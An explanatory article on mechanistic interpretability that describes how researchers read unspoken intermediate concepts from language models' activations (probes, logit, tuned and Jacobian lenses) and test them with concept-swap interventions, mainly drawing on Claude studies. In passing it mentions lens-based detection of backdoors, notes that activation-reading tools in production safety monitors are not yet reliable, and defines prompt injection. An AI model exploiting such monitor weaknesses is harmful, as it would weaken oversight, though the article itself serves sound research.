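# Intermediate concepts inside language models: the evidence, and how far it generalises from one model family

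## What does it mean for a model to hold a concept before it answers?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". A person would first work out that the animal is a spider, then recall that spiders have eight legs. The word "spider" links these two steps but appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The network may represent "spider" internally before it produces "8", or it may reach "8" without doing so. The text alone doesn't show which, because the answer is the same either way.

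Gurnee and colleagues (2026) used this prompt in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's study of what its own Claude models represent internally. The prompt is a two-hop question, which a solver answers by joining two facts, the first supplying a term that the second needs. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, write this structure as r₂(r₁(e₁)) = e₃. In one of their examples, e₁ is Scarlett Johansson, r₁ takes a person to their year of birth, and r₂ takes a year to the country that hosted that year's Summer Olympics. The answer e₃ is the United States, and the middle term e₂, which they call the bridge entity, is 1984. A broader name for e₂ is an intermediate concept, which is something a solver must work out to reach the answer but that appears in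 neither the question nor the answer.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a persistent "compositionality gap", in which models answer two single-fact questions correctly but fail the two-hop question that combines them.

### From tokens to a prediction

A separate program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, has 34 layers. A forward pass is one run through the whole stack, from the input text to a prediction of the next token. To produce a longer reply, the model makes one forward pass per token, adding each new token to the input before the next pass.

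At every token position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Layers contain attention blocks, which carry information from earlier token positions to later ones, and MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks, which process the information at a single position. At the first layer the residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer a fixed matrix, the unembedding, converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and on the spider prompt "8" scores highest. A network's activations are the internal numbers it computes for a particular input.

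If a later layer needs a result from an earlier one, that result has to travel through the residual stream. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whom Anthropic asked to publicly assess the Claude study, builds on this point in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). A network that evaluates (3 + 4) × 2 in one forward pass would naturally compute a seven first. The seven is in neither the question nor the answer, but it should be in the residual stream somewhere between the layer that produces it and the layer that doubles it. The same should be true of "spider" if the model really takes two steps.

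Single neurons are a poor place to look for a concept. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, says that a concept usually spreads over many activations, while one neuron may take part in several unrelated computations. Many researchers work instead from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations. In the simplest case, the subspace has one dimension, and the concept corresponds to a direction, given by a vector v with as many entries as the residual stream. Multiplying v and an activation h entry by entry and summing the products gives an estimate of how much of the concept h contains. If the concept is "spider", adding a multiple of v to h puts more "spider" into the activation, and subtracting it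 takes some out.

Nanda gives a reason to expect one consistent direction per concept at each layer. Many circuits in a network may produce "basketball", starting from the names of different players, and many others may use it, so a shared format is efficient, like a common interface in software. This is an argument about what a well-organised network would do. Nanda also points out that if only one circuit writes a concept and only one other reads it, the pair may use a private format, and a search along the shared direction could miss the concept.

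### Silent steps and written steps

A model can also write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, for example by stating that the animal is a spider before it gives the number. This step is then not hidden, because "spider" has become part of the text that later forward passes take as input. The puzzle arises when the model answers at once. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an earlier Anthropic study, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) say that Claude 3.5 Haiku takes steps "in its head", meaning within the forward pass rather than in a chain of thought. Yang and colleagues speak of latent reasoning, and exclude any case in which the model writes the bridge entity before its answer.

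Silent reasoning is limited to a fixed number of sequential steps because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Gurnee and colleagues note that to go further, a model has to write intermediate results into the text and read them back. The two kinds of reasoning can also work together. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of how model design affects what models learn in training, points out that if silent reasoning lets each written step cover two hops instead of one, a chain of thought of the same length can in principle cover twice as many.

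Latent two-hop reasoning is hard for small models to learn. In *Physics of Language Models*, every model scored at least 99.1% when the prompt asked directly for a person's year of birth. When the model had to find the year through a second, unnamed person, most models stayed near random guessing. Only the largest, with 8 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%.

Big commercial models do better. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. He designed them so that always giving the most likely answer would score under 5%. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model since superseded, got 60% of the two-hop and 34% of the three-hop questions right, compared with 9.7% and 3.9% for the much older GPT-4. Greenblatt could not fully turn off Gemini's written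 reasoning, so he marked any reply that included reasoning as wrong. There is still a small chance that some reasoning went unreported.

In that test, Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% when a count from 1 to 300 followed the question as filler, and 46% without it. The reasoning is still latent with the filler, because the count contains no intermediate result, but the count does give the network several hundred more token positions at which to compute.

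### Decodability, use and derivation

Suppose a model answers "8" without writing anything first. The claim that it held the concept "spider" before answering can mean three things, each stronger than the last and each needing its own kind of evidence.

The weakest sense of holding a concept is decodability, which means that somebody with access to the model's activations can recover "spider" from them. A readout is enough to establish this. The most common kind is a linear probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains on activations labelled for the concept. A probe can score well just by memorising which words go with which label, so careful studies also train one on random labels and compare the two. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, shows another kind of readout for Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the spider question. Qwen answers correctly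 without writing any reasoning, and "spiders" is first in the list of decoded words.

Finding "spider" with a probe is good evidence that the concept is present, but much weaker evidence that the model uses it to answer. In Nanda's account of factual recall, a model reading "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" retrieves what it has learned about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before it reads "sport". It retrieves both "basketball" and "Chicago", so a probe could find "Chicago" there even though the model doesn't need it to answer. Similarly, the words "spins webs" might call up "spider" however the model then arrives at "8".

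Saying that a model uses a concept is a stronger claim, because it means the answer depends on that concept. To test it, a researcher has to remove or change the concept in the activations and see whether the output changes. The results often disagree with those from probes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) used activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another, to study vision models that count objects in images. At the final layer, probes accurately read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects, but patching those activations had no effect on the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped the prediction, although probes recovered little about the count.

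*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports the same gap in small networks that processed nested brackets, a task simple enough that the correct mechanism was known in advance. Three variables could be decoded, but the networks did not rely on all of them. For two-hop questions, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites earlier work in which models retrieved the right bridge entity, but their higher layers then often failed to use it.

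The strongest claim is that the model computes "spider" before it has the answer and derives "8" from it. An intervention that only spoils the answer cannot show this. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance (changing a component changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the component contributes to the computation). It uses an example from neuroscience. When experimenters suddenly silence a certain region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's song breaks down at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing had disturbed other circuits downstream, which made the region look more essential than it was. Similarly, when a researcher disables an attention head in a language model, later components can partly compensate.

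Hu and colleagues recommend stating exactly which operation a component is supposed to perform and then testing what follows from that. If the model derives its answer to the spider prompt from the concept "spider", then "spider" should have its effect at earlier layers than "8" does. Replacing "spider" with "ant" should also produce a specific wrong answer, "6", whereas an intervention that only did damage might produce any number or none. The replacement should not affect the part of the computation that registers a question about legs. Gurnee and colleagues made this replacement in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model answered "6".

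Even when changing an intermediate concept produces the predicted wrong answer, the model may not have derived its original answer from that concept. Nanda considers a prompt about the capital of the country that makes champagne. A network might contain a general direction for Frenchness, which yields "France" when combined with "is a country" and "Paris" when combined with "is a capital". It could then go from champagne to Paris without passing through France, and an intervention on "France" might still change the answer by shifting the Frenchness that "France" and "Paris" share. Nanda thinks this is unlikely for the Claude results because of the order in which the interventions took effect.

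### The shortcut from webs to eight

The main alternative to derivation is a shortcut, a learned association that gives the right answer without the intermediate step. Webs, legs and the number eight presumably occur together in many texts about spiders, so a network trained on those texts could learn to go straight from "spins webs" and "legs" to "8".

Yang and colleagues say that a model can exploit a shortcut whenever it can answer correctly from only part of the question. They distinguish two kinds. In a subject-object shortcut, the answer often appears with the subject in training text, as "United States" often appears with "Scarlett Johansson". In a relation-object shortcut, the answer is a frequent one for that type of question, regardless of the subject. Subject-object shortcuts are a serious problem for the spider example, but relation-object shortcuts are not much of one, since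 the most likely guess for how many legs an unspecified animal has would be four or two.

Decoding "spider" from a model's activations cannot rule out a shortcut from the prompt straight to "8". "Spider" could well be decodable even in a model that took the shortcut, for the same reason that "Chicago" is decodable after "Michael Jordan". Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model is a better test, because a model that relied only on the shortcut would still answer "8". A model can also use both routes in one forward pass, as Lindsey and colleagues concluded for a prompt that leads from Dallas through Texas to Austin. In that case, the question is how much each route contributes to the answer.

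### Why it matters that the model is Claude

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share much of their design, data and training. Examples include Claude, Qwen, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Many of the best-known results on intermediate concepts come from Claude. Lindsey and colleagues studied a single model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and used Opus 4.6 for some analyses. Agreement among these models is useful but not independent evidence, because a pattern that comes from Anthropic's training data or methods could appear in all of them.

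Outsiders cannot check the Claude experiments directly, because reading or altering activations requires access to a model's parameters, which Anthropic does not publish. Other researchers can apply the same methods to open-weight models, whose parameters are public, and Neuronpedia offers ready-made readout tools for 36 of them. Such work tests whether the finding holds in other models, but it can't reveal a mistake in the original measurements.

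Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and say they cannot guarantee that it operates in others. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes. Nanda reproduced the core claims of the later Claude study on Qwen 3.6 27B, but still suspects that some of the finer details will not carry over between models. Differences in training data are one plausible reason. Claude appears to represent concepts in English by default, even when the prompt is in another language, and Nanda expects Chinese models to use a mixture of Chinese and English.

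Model families may also differ in how much they use the concepts that researchers can decode from them. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether four models encode which broader concept a narrower one belongs to, and whether the directions that encode this relation influence the model's word predictions. Researchers could decode the relation in all four models. The directions had a relatively strong influence on predictions in two Llama models, but their influence was often weak in Qwen3 14B. Someone who studied only the Llama models might have concluded that models generally use the relations that researchers can decode.

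## How can an unspoken concept be read from inside a model?

An activation is a list of several thousand numbers, none of them labelled "spider". To find out whether the list encodes that concept, researchers need a readout, a method that turns activations into something a person can read. The need has grown as models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a statement of Anthropic's research plans, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought.

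### Probes

A linear probe computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, W and b are the probe's learned parameters, and g converts the result into a prediction. Training a probe for "spider" requires activations from prompts that imply a spider and from prompts that imply something else, so the researcher must choose the concept beforehand. A probe can therefore confirm a guess, but it can't reveal an intermediate concept that nobody thought to look for.

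*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, uses the term selectivity for the gap in accuracy between a probe and its random-label control. If a probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones, most of its success could come from the probe memorising the labels.

Probes with nonlinear layers are more powerful, but this makes their results harder to interpret. Given activations that encode "animal", "spins" and "webs", such a probe might compute "spider" itself, even if the model never did. Barez and colleagues recommend the simplest probe that works. They also warn that a low score doesn't show the concept is absent, since the probe may be too weak to find it.

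### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels and no training. It takes the activation h_ℓ at an intermediate layer ℓ and applies the model's own output step to it:

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm is the rescaling that the model applies before its output, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result ranks the whole vocabulary as if the network had stopped at layer ℓ. "Spider" can rank high even when the prompt doesn't ask about spiders.

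The logit lens assumes that an intermediate layer stores a concept along the same direction as the final layer. This is reasonable near the end of the network, where few layers remain to change that direction, but less so in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a paper on detecting hidden backdoors in models, cites earlier findings that logit-lens readouts favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. If the lens finds "spider" in one model family but not in another, the families may differ only in how well the lens works on them.

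Belrose and colleagues developed the tuned lens to correct the mismatch between layers. For each layer they train a matrix A_ℓ and a bias vector b_ℓ, and read out softmax(W_U(A_ℓh_ℓ + b_ℓ)). Training minimises the difference between this probability distribution and the model's final output distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

That training target is a problem when looking for intermediate concepts. A perfect tuned lens would show "8" at every layer of the spider prompt and never "spider", because "8" is the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that the learned matrix had almost no effect in the early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens at predicting the output came from the bias, which is the same for every prompt.

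### Dictionaries and free text

Another approach learns concept directions from the activations themselves. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. A feature can represent an idea that no single word expresses, and researchers don't have to specify it in advance.

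Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, though, and naming its features is a separate step that can go wrong. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and dictionaries that change with the random seed used in training. A dictionary without a "spider" feature is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such concept.

The most expressive readouts describe an activation in sentences. Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses the model itself to produce the description. A researcher gives the model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and inserts the activation at the question mark. The pattern of repetition encourages the model to name whatever the activation encodes. But the model was never trained to take in activations this way, so the inserted activation can put it in a state unlike any that occurred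 in training and distort the description. LatentQA avoids this by training a second model on activations paired with questions and answers about them.

A trained describer may report a concept that the original model did not compute, because it can recover the prompt from the activation and draw its own conclusions. With the spider prompt, it could recover "the animal that spins webs" and infer "spider" itself. Barez and colleagues cite recent studies that found such failures to be severe and common.

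Natural language autoencoders add a check on the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the model under study and are rewarded for accurate reconstruction. In three Claude models, the descriptions became more informative over training. But the training doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness, and a description that mentions "the animal that spins webs" might allow as good a reconstruction as one that mentions "spider".

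Some of Anthropic's production monitors already use tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Like the logit lens, it ranks the vocabulary, but it does not assume that directions keep their meaning from layer to layer. Instead, it measures what the later layers do with a direction.

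A slight change to the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream at position t and at later positions t′. For a very small change, the effect is proportional to the change and is described by a matrix of partial derivatives called the Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t. The entry in row i and column j gives the change in number i of the final vector per unit of change in number j of the intermediate one.

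Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices to get one per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average E runs over source positions t, over all positions t′ at or after t, and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text that resembles the model's training data. The readout is then

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓh_ℓ))

This method is the same as the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. J_ℓ is the identity at the end of the network, so the two methods agree there.

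Averaging matters because the Jacobian for one prompt mixes an activation's general tendency to make the model produce a certain word with how the model uses that activation in that prompt. On the spider prompt, more "spider" in the activation should raise the score of "8", because the question is about legs. Elsewhere the same activation might raise the score of "web" or "venom". Across contexts, it should consistently make the model more likely to produce the word "spider" when there is occasion to name the animal. Averaging over later positions helps too, since that occasion may come several tokens later. With as few as ten prompts, the lens already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts brought modest gains.

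The lens also gives a concept direction for every token. For a token whose row in the unembedding matrix is u, the J-lens vector is v = J_ℓᵀu. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which compares these vectors between language and vision models, shows that, to first order, a step along v raises the token's average score more than an equally long step in any other direction.

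### A lens in two dimensions

A toy model shows how this works. Its residual stream has two entries, its vocabulary has three tokens, and the example leaves out the norm and softmax steps. In one context, the later layers turn an activation (x, y) into (2x + y, −x), and in another they turn it into (−2x + y, −x). Averaging the two results gives (y, −x). The effect of x on the first entry cancels because it has opposite signs in the two contexts, while the effect of y remains because it is the same in both.

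For the activation h = (1, 2), the logit lens multiplies h directly by each token's output direction u. The J-lens first applies the average map, which gives (2, −1).

| Token | Output direction u | Logit-lens score | J-lens vector v | J-lens score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spider | (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| ant | (0, 1) | 2 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| web | (0, −1) | −2 | (1, 0) | 1 |

The logit lens ranks "ant" first because it treats the second entry as if it already had the meaning it has at the output. The J-lens accounts for the later layers and ranks "spider" first.

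### The J-space

The table also shows why identifying the concepts in an activation takes some care. There are more tokens than dimensions, so the same activation can be decomposed in several ways. For example, (1, 2) equals two parts "spider" plus one part "web", but also two parts "spider" minus one part "ant". Gurnee and colleagues narrow the choice by allowing only non-negative weights and at most k vectors, where k is usually 25 or less. The J-space is the set of activations that equal such a sum. With k = 2, the toy model's J-space is the upper half of the plane, so (0, −1) lies outside it.

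Most activations are not exactly in the J-space, so an algorithm searches for the closest point that is. In the toy model with k = 1, that point is (0, 2), or two parts "spider", and the remainder is (1, 0). In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a typical activation contained around 25 J-lens vectors at above-chance levels. Together they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance beyond what an equal number of random directions would explain. Most of what the residual stream encodes is therefore outside the J-space.

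A concept's place in the ranking and its weight in the decomposition are separate measurements that can give different results. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a study of how concepts come to appear in the lens, found a rank correlation of only 0.24 between them. The weight was exactly zero in 90.9% of activations. So a high rank for "spider" doesn't establish that "spider" is part of the activation's J-space component.

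Several words in a readout can reflect a single thought. After Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the J-lens readout included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". Gurnee and colleagues then gave the model 80-word lists drawn from a single category. Nearly all 80 words appeared in the readouts within the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. When the words were unrelated, the readouts contained only about six of those it had read at any one time. The researchers conclude that the model was representing the category through its members. "Spider" in a readout could likewise belong to a cluster of words for small crawling animals, so a careful reader checks which other words appear with it.

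### Three lenses on known intermediates

To compare the J-lens with its predecessors, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts they knew in advance. The sets covered two-hop questions, word associations, translation, arithmetic with an order of operations, rhyming poetry and misspelled words. Each intermediate was a single token that appeared neither in the prompt nor as the predicted output. A lens counted as recovering the intermediate if that token ranked among its top k tokens at any layer, and the team summarised the recovery rates over a range of k.

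The J-lens came first on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-hop questions and associations and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry. In those two sets, the token after the readout position was a full stop or a line break, so a method that predicts the next token was unlikely to find the concept.

To answer one two-hop prompt, the model had to identify Mars and then its colour. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network, with "Mars" only at lower ranks in some layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below 58% depth. The authors chose this prompt and five others to illustrate how the older lenses fail, so the six prompt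 sets are better evidence of how often they fail. The authors also designed the J-lens and the test. Still, the J-lens's modest lead on two-hop questions suggests that older logit-lens results on such questions keep much of their value.

The lenses ranked differently at predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worst through most of the network. Poor prediction doesn't count against a lens meant to find intermediate concepts, since a readout that predicted the output perfectly would show "8" everywhere on the spider prompt and hide the step in between. It isn't evidence that the lens works, though, because a lens that returned random words would also predict badly. The evidence for the J-lens comes from its recovery of known intermediates and from tests that alter the activations. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens direction for an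 intermediate disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer more often.

### What the J-lens can miss

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. Barez and colleagues mention "photoperiodism", the response of organisms to day length, which a tokeniser may split into several pieces. If only "photo" appears, the concept could just as well be photography. Gurnee and colleagues have tried deriving vectors for longer words and phrases but expect others can improve on their methods.

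Even a correct readout lists words without showing how they relate. If "spider", "legs" and "eight" all appear, a reader can't tell from the list whether the model has connected eight with the spider's legs or merely activated three related words. At other positions, the top tokens make no sense to a human reader. They could be noise from the averaging, traces of concepts without a single-token name, or real content that nobody has recognised. Gurnee and colleagues haven't measured how often this happens.

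The J-lens finds very little in roughly the first third of the layers. Either these layers hold no concepts that the model could put into words, or they hold them in a form the lens cannot read. An experiment that didn't use the lens suggests that something in the model does change at around that depth. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country name in a sentence with a blend of two countries' input vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly between the two countries as the blend changed. In layers from about 38% depth onward, it switched abruptly from one country to the other, as if the model had settled on one interpretation.

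But there is also evidence that the lens works badly in early layers. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found that in Qwen3-8B the J-lens's linear approximation has less error in layers closer to the output. So an early readout could be meaningless whatever the layer contains. Until someone separates these explanations, the absence of "spider" from early readouts isn't evidence that the concept is absent there.

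### What does the average Jacobian measure?

Yan and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, offer a mathematical account of the J-lens as a forecast. Let y = f(h) be the average final-layer vector over the current and later positions, given an intermediate activation h. The straight-line prediction of y from h with the smallest mean squared error has the slope W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹. To connect this slope to the J-lens, they use an identity that follows from integration by parts:

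E[J_f(h)] = −E[f(h) s(h)ᵀ]

The left-hand side is the average Jacobian. On the right-hand side, s(h) is the gradient of log p(h), where p is the probability density of the activations. If the activations follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ), and the right-hand side equals W*. The J-lens is then the best linear forecast of what the model's final layer will hold, on average, from this position onwards. The tuned lens forecasts only the next token, which helps explain why the two give such different readouts.

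Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that activations in language models are far from normally distributed, with a few entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues include an error term for departures from normality, but the larger that term is, the less the forecast interpretation explains.

The alternative from Ostrow and colleagues needs no such assumption. They show that the strength with which the averaged matrix responds to a direction v is a product of three quantities:

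‖J_ℓv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small push along v has on the final layer. The coherence ρ_τ(v) measures how well the effects agree across later positions, and ρ_c(v) measures how well they agree across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1. In the toy model, a push along (1, 0) produces (2, −1) in one context and (−2, −1) in the other. Each effect has size 2.24, but their first components cancel, so ρ_c is about 0.45 and the product is 1. A push along (0, 1) has an effect of size 1 that is identical in both contexts, so ρ_c is 1 and the product is also 1.

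In four open-weight models, the J-lens directions were consistently more coherent than random ones, as the theory predicts. The theory also makes it less surprising that the J-space accounts for so little of the variance, because the formula does not include how much activations vary along v. It also suggests that the lens will tend to miss directions whose effects are strong in every context but differ between contexts, because such effects can nearly vanish from the average. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of an instruction such as "today is opposite day", which changes how a model has to process everything after it.

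The averaging can also add noise, which several groups have tried to reduce. Yan and colleagues measured how strongly each position affects each later one and found that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect. They rebuilt the lens for Qwen3-8B from only the strongest 20% of pairs and counted the combinations of layer and position at which an intermediate concept ranked in the top ten. Across six tasks, the average count rose from 18.7 to 22.1, with most of the gain coming from translation, arithmetic and misspellings. On two-hop questions the count fell from 16.6 to 16.4, so this filter doesn't help with questions like the spider prompt.

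They also report that the total effect declines with depth, which is harder to interpret. *Gathered, Not Admitted* points out that a network could compute the same function with its residual stream scaled up or down at each layer. This rescaling changes the size of the Jacobians but not the ranking of tokens, so differences in raw size between layers may reflect only scale.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present the J++ lens as preliminary work in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and uses learned weights to combine the Jacobians into one matrix. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The method also borrows a technique for calculating the Jacobians from another variant, the R-lens, and filters out spurious tokens afterwards. In their tests, it recovered intermediate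 concepts more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens.

### From readout to use

The J-lens comes closer to causal evidence than a probe does, because its directions come from effects on the model's output. Barez and colleagues describe it as aiming to show what the model is computing, whereas the older lenses show what it is about to predict. But the "spider" direction is calculated from effects on producing the word "spider", averaged over a thousand other prompts, so it doesn't include the effect of "spider" on "8" in this prompt.

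In the toy model, the average can be far from the individual case. The J-lens gives "spider" a score of 2 for the activation (1, 2). In the second context, however, the later layers turn that activation into (0, −1), which gives "spider" a score of 0 and puts "web" first. The lens would give the same readout for this activation in both contexts because it always uses the average map.

Gurnee and colleagues found something similar in Claude. When they gave it passages in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" inside the model changed the language it named, but it still continued the text in Spanish. The readouts alone did not show this difference.

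## How is a concept-swap experiment designed?

A concept swap tests whether a model's answer depends on a concept that researchers have found with a readout. They keep the prompt the same and, during a forward pass, exchange the amounts of two concept directions, such as "spider" and "ant". They then check whether the model gives the answer that the new concept implies.

### From question to score

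The experiment starts with questions that the model answers correctly in one forward pass, without writing anything first. The model must also be able to recall the relevant fact about the replacement concept. If it can't recall how many legs an ant has, even a perfect swap won't produce "6". For their systematic tests, Gurnee and colleagues used 50 two-hop prompts whose intermediate concepts were known and had single-token names. Sonnet 4.5 answered nearly all the prompts correctly.

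Next, the researcher uses a lens to check that the intermediate concept is readable, and at which layers. *J-Space* gives an example from the 34-layer Gemma 3 4B. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" first appears in the J-lens readout at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before "legs" and "claws" replace it at layer 25. Those layers are a natural place to try a swap. The exact token matters too, because "spider", "Spider" and "spiders" can each have their own direction. The *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a public tool for running swaps on open-weight models, tells users to copy the token from the readout, including any leading space.

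The replacement normally comes from the same category as the original, so that the question still makes sense. A question about the number of legs makes sense if "spider" is replaced with "ant", but not if it is replaced with "Tuesday". The replacement must also imply a different answer. Swapping "spider" for "scorpion" would not work here, because scorpions also have eight legs.

The researcher then reruns the same prompt while altering the model's activations at chosen layers and token positions, and compares the new output with a prediction made beforehand, in this case "6".

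### The swap algebra

Take one layer and one token position. Let h be the activation, v_s the direction for the source concept ("spider") and v_t the direction for the target concept ("ant"). The two directions form the columns of a matrix, V = [v_s v_t]. Gurnee and colleagues define the swap as

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + αV(σ(c) − c)

The coordinates c = (c_s, c_t) give the amount of each direction in h. The pseudoinverse of V, written V⁺, finds the amounts that bring c_s v_s + c_t v_t as close as possible to h. The function σ exchanges the two coordinates, and α sets the strength of the intervention, normally 1. The part of h at right angles to both directions stays the same.

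For example, let v_s = (1, 0, 0) represent "spider", v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0) represent "ant", and h = (2.12, 0.16, 5). The coordinates are (2, 0.2), because 2v_s + 0.2v_t = (2.12, 0.16, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 0, 5). Swapping the coordinates gives 0.2v_s + 2v_t = (1.4, 1.6, 0), and adding the remainder back gives h′ = (1.4, 1.6, 5).

A plain dot product would have given the wrong amounts. The dot product of h with v_t is 1.4, although h contains only 0.2 parts "ant". The other 1.2 comes from "spider", because the two directions overlap: v_s · v_t = 0.6, and there are two parts "spider". The pseudoinverse removes this overlap:

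c_t = (1.4 − 0.6 × 2.12) / (1 − 0.6²) = 0.128 / 0.64 = 0.2

If a researcher exchanged the dot products, 2.12 and 1.4, instead of the coordinates, the result would be 1.28 parts "spider" and 0.92 parts "ant". "Spider" would remain the stronger concept, so the model might well still answer "8". The researcher could wrongly conclude that the answer didn't depend on "spider".

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version of the same swap:

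h′ = h + α(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

A swap adds a multiple of the difference between the "spider" and "ant" directions to the activation. The size of the change depends on how much more "spider" than "ant" the activation contained, so if the two amounts are equal, the swap changes nothing. A failed swap may therefore mean that the chosen direction was barely active, rather than that the model doesn't use the concept.

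The length of the vectors also affects the result of the swap. If v_t were twice as long, the coordinate for "ant" would be 0.1, and the swap would give (2.5, 3.2, 5), a much larger change. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), a study of models that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly, removes this source of variation by using directions of length 1.

Repeating a swap can also undo it. Applying the formula to (1.4, 1.6, 5) gives back (2.12, 0.16, 5). This matters in practice because researchers usually intervene at many layers in a row, and each layer passes on most of what it receives. One solution is to clamp the two coordinates, holding them at fixed values throughout the chosen layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe the swaps on the spider prompt and similar examples as clamped.

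The same method works for groups of words. Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" to change the antonym that Claude gave for the Chinese word for "small". For concepts without a single-token name, they built directions by averaging activations from passages that lead up to the name. When they used these directions to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven on a question about the nationality of *Swan Lake*'s composer, the answer changed from "Russian" to "German". Swapping the J-lens directions for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not have this effect.

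Researchers also use two simpler edits. Injection adds a multiple of one direction, and ablation removes a direction. Injecting "ant" leaves "spider" in place, so the two concepts may compete. Ablating "spider" tests whether the model needs the concept but, unlike a swap, doesn't let researchers predict a specific wrong answer.

### Patching from a second prompt

Activation patching, an older design, needs no concept directions because it takes the new activation from a run on a second prompt. Geiger and colleagues developed a version called the interchange intervention and used it in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) to test explicit hypotheses about how a network computes its answers.

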